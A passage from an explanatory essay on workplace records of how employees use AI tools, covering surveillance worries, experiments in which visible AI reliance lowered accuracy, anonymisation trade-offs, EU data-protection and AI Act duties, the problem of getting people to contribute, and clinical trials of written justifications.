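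If the manager punishes Nadia, her next comment may be "Handled according to procedure", which would be hard to use against her but would not help Tomas.

### Surveillance and defensive writing

General practitioners in England described a similar temptation when patients gained online access to their notes. In the survey *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care*, which did not concern AI, many said they would have to limit what they wrote. One doctor usually listed possible diagnoses and further tests to help colleagues who might see the patient next, but expected to make these notes worse on purpose because they could frighten patients. The next doctor would then lose the same kind of information that Tomas needs. However, the doctors surveyed worried more about upsetting patients than about their employers, and the survey did not compare notes from before and after patients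 gained access.

The mental-health clinicians in *Charting The Sociotechnical Gap in XAI* had a related worry about the prototype that analysed Facebook posts. Patients who knew that clinicians could see their posts might censor themselves or stop posting.

Employers already have many ways to watch their staff. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) lists email and internet monitoring, cameras, software that records keystrokes, and tools that analyse computer logs for signs of insider threats. A 4W record would add employees' own accounts of their reasoning, which most of these tools cannot collect.

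People may also change their decisions when others can see how much they rely on AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 freelancers through Upwork to categorise images. For each image, they gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. A human resources specialist evaluated the workers, and these evaluations guided which 30% would be offered more work at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

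| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the AI's answer** | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| **Final accuracy** | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also became no better at choosing when to switch. They followed the AI less, so they gave about 27 fewer correct answers in every 1,000. All of them knew the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be in another session of the same task. Telling them the specialist knew about their good track records did not help either.

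Their fear had some basis. Almog later had returning workers rate each other. Each rater's pay depended on the accuracy of the worker they ended up paired with. On average, raters penalised a worker slightly more for following the AI three more times than for getting one more answer wrong.

A company might store employees' first judgments in a 4W record to reduce conformity, and a manager could then easily calculate the same switching rate. The record would also include reasons and outcomes, which the evaluators in the experiment did not see, and these might make following the AI look more respectable. If they don't, sellers may reject good prices to look independent. Later readers would see many rejections and conclude that the tool is worse than it is.

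Measures of AI use can also reveal too little to judge anyone by. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) studies a company that meters how many tokens (the small units of text that language models process) its engineers' coding agents use. The company could not tell from the total what the engineers accomplished, so it also ran an anonymous survey about what they used the tools for and how much time they saved. The survey also asked whether they had lost time because of colleagues' material that seemed AI-generated, which people might not answer frankly under their own names.

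### How much to show

Many interviewees from healthcare and government services worried more about full visibility than salespeople did, perhaps because salespeople are used to colleagues knowing their results. However, this contrast rests on few people. The listed participants include five from healthcare (four designers and one doctor) and one consultant from government and non-profit work. Their concerns may be well founded, but they are mostly not first-hand reports from clinicians or officials.

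Interviewees did not want others to see sensitive information such as their past performance, and some feared that employers would force them to share it. A designer of cybersecurity tools asked who would see the information and what they could do with it. Some suggested showing only job titles or combined figures, and one proposed letting each team decide. These options protect different things:

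| What readers see | What it protects | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| **Full names** | Nothing about the writer | None of the expected benefits, if people still write honestly |
| **Roles or experience only** | The writer from casual blame | An easy way to contact the writer or give them credit |
| **Full names, but only within the team** | The writer from other departments | Learning between teams, and company-wide audits unless auditors have separate access |
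| **Aggregate counts** | Individual decisions, if the group is large | Reasons, individual precedents and the ability to trace responsibility |

Even without names, SecureCorp's analysts may recognise each other by their years of experience. If only one junior analyst was on duty at 2:40 a.m., removing Nadia's name from her entry does little to hide her identity. Counts can also reveal identities in small groups. If the tool shows that one of three analysts rejected an alert, the two who accepted it can identify the third by talking to each other.

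A company could hide names and still keep some of their benefits. Tomas might see "junior analyst, night shift" instead of Nadia's name, with a button to send her a question that she could answer or ignore. An auditor investigating a serious incident could unlock her name, and the tool would notify her. Limiting access to the team would not protect Nadia from her own manager if the manager belongs to the team.

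These protections depend on rules about who can access the names, which the company would still store. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, covers these records because a named entry is personal data about its writer. The employer needs a legal basis for collecting the data and has to tell employees what it is for and who will receive it. It must collect no more than that purpose requires and keep the data no longer than necessary. Employees can ask for a copy. An employer that collects entries so that analysts can learn from each other can't freely reuse them for an incompatible purpose, which could well include ranking analysts for dismissal. The regulation also protects clients' employees, such as Karen Lim, whom Ruth named in her comment.

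The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties if an employer uses AI to judge people from the record. It classes AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, and requires employers to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using one. Software that scored analysts from their entries would probably count as high-risk, though a searchable list of comments normally would not. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date is in force.

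### Who does the writing

Even employees with nothing to fear from the record may not want to write in it. A designer of cancer-care systems said it was very hard to get oncologists to give feedback to software because they were short of time and felt they were working "for free".

*Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) described this problem in software for cooperative work. One example is a program that schedules meetings by searching everyone's electronic calendar for a free time. The manager who calls the meeting benefits, but subordinates have to maintain calendars they would not otherwise use. If they don't, the program treats their empty calendars as free time and books meetings that clash with other commitments. Gaps in a 4W record can similarly mislead a reader, who may take the absence of complaints about an AI as a sign that it works well.

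Suppose ten analysts each write an entry that takes three minutes and saves each of the other nine people one minute. Each analyst then spends three minutes and saves nine. But an analyst who stops writing still saves nine minutes and spends none. If all ten reason this way, there will be no entries to save anyone time.

Grudin doubted that leaving the extra work to individual choice would succeed, because such software needs nearly everyone to take part. Ordering people to do it is also difficult, because a company may rewrite job descriptions for a major computer system but not for every program that runs on it. Grudin thought the best solution was to make sure that everyone benefits directly, and to reduce the extra work or reward people for it.

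One advantage of social transparency over the meeting scheduler is that the people who write entries also read them. The exchange is still uneven, because experienced analysts can write the most useful comments but have the least need to read other people's. If they don't contribute, newcomers will mainly learn from other newcomers.

Contributing takes less effort when people are asked for only a short reason. SalesCorp's sellers wrote about 400 of these in a week, which is the best evidence that busy people will contribute, although a week is too short to show that they will continue. The doctors in Riyadh almost never typed a reason, but they were trying to get past an interruption, whereas the sellers had wanted to know how colleagues used Kuro.

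**Voting.** A vote takes even less effort, and the "+1" marks in SalesCorp's spreadsheet also showed writers that someone had found their comments useful. But votes cannot replace comments. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a pilot in which clinicians could rate an AI assistant's responses with one click. They rated 47 of 815 responses (5.8%) and added comments to 18 of those ratings, 13 of which were negative. A record built this way would be nearly empty, and most of its explanations would be about failures.

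**Automatic capture.** Logging the rest of an entry automatically, as Ruth's pricing tool does, saves people the easiest part of the work, but they still have to write the reason, which is the hardest part. It also takes away their choice about what to disclose. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues warn that systems that automatically link employees to knowledge can harm relationships at work if they get the links wrong or expose people's work without explicit consent and proper context. Employees may also wonder which parts of their work others can see. Nadia may accept a record she writes herself but object to one that logs how many seconds she spent on each alert.

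A company could reward people for entries that colleagues mark as useful, if the tool records who wrote them. It should not reward the number of entries, because that would encourage people to write many uninformative ones, such as "as discussed".

### When having to give a reason changes the decision

Writing a reason might also improve the writer's own work, if people decide more carefully when they know that others will read their reasons. The best-known evidence comes from a 2016 trial of antibiotic prescribing by Meeker and colleagues, which involved no AI. When clinicians prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help, the software prompted them to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. Other clinicians received messages comparing their prescribing with that of their peers.

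USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing when the interventions ended and a year later:

| | At the end | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| **Written justification** | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| **Comparison with peers** | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| **Neither (control clinics)** | 14% | 12% |

The gap between the justification group and the control clinics shrank from about 8 percentage points to about 2 after the software stopped prompting for justifications. Peer comparison had a more lasting effect. According to Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers suggested that clinicians in the peer comparison group had come to see careful prescribing as part of their professional self-image, while those in the justification group had depended on the prompts. If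 so, a company that wants lasting improvement might do well to send employees feedback on their own decisions, which it can do without showing their names to anyone else.

Not every test of written justifications has found an effect. In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the antibiotic prescribing rate for infections that did not call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the fall was not significantly related to justifications or to either of the other interventions. All the clinicians had first completed an educational module, which may have been enough to change their behaviour, and the pilot may have been too small to detect further effects. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a later review of randomised trials in children, found that interventions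 with accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than other interventions.

A trial on opioid painkillers, *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, asked clinicians for justifications that others could read. The committees that oversaw the hospital software asked the researchers not to state in the record that a clinician had left the justification blank. Leaving this out spares busy clinicians some embarrassment but also weakens the pressure to give a reason.

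Making reasons visible helped in the antibiotic trial, but making AI use visible lowered accuracy in Almog's experiment. The results may differ because of what people thought would make them look good. The antibiotics were already unnecessary under medical guidelines, so clinicians who wanted to protect their reputations had to prescribe fewer of them. Almog's workers thought that following the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment, and they protected their reputations by rejecting advice that would have made them more accurate. Nadia has no guideline for deciding whether a night-time transfer is a backup or a theft. If her managers punish missed threats but never false alarms, she can protect herself by escalating every alert, whatever reason she types.
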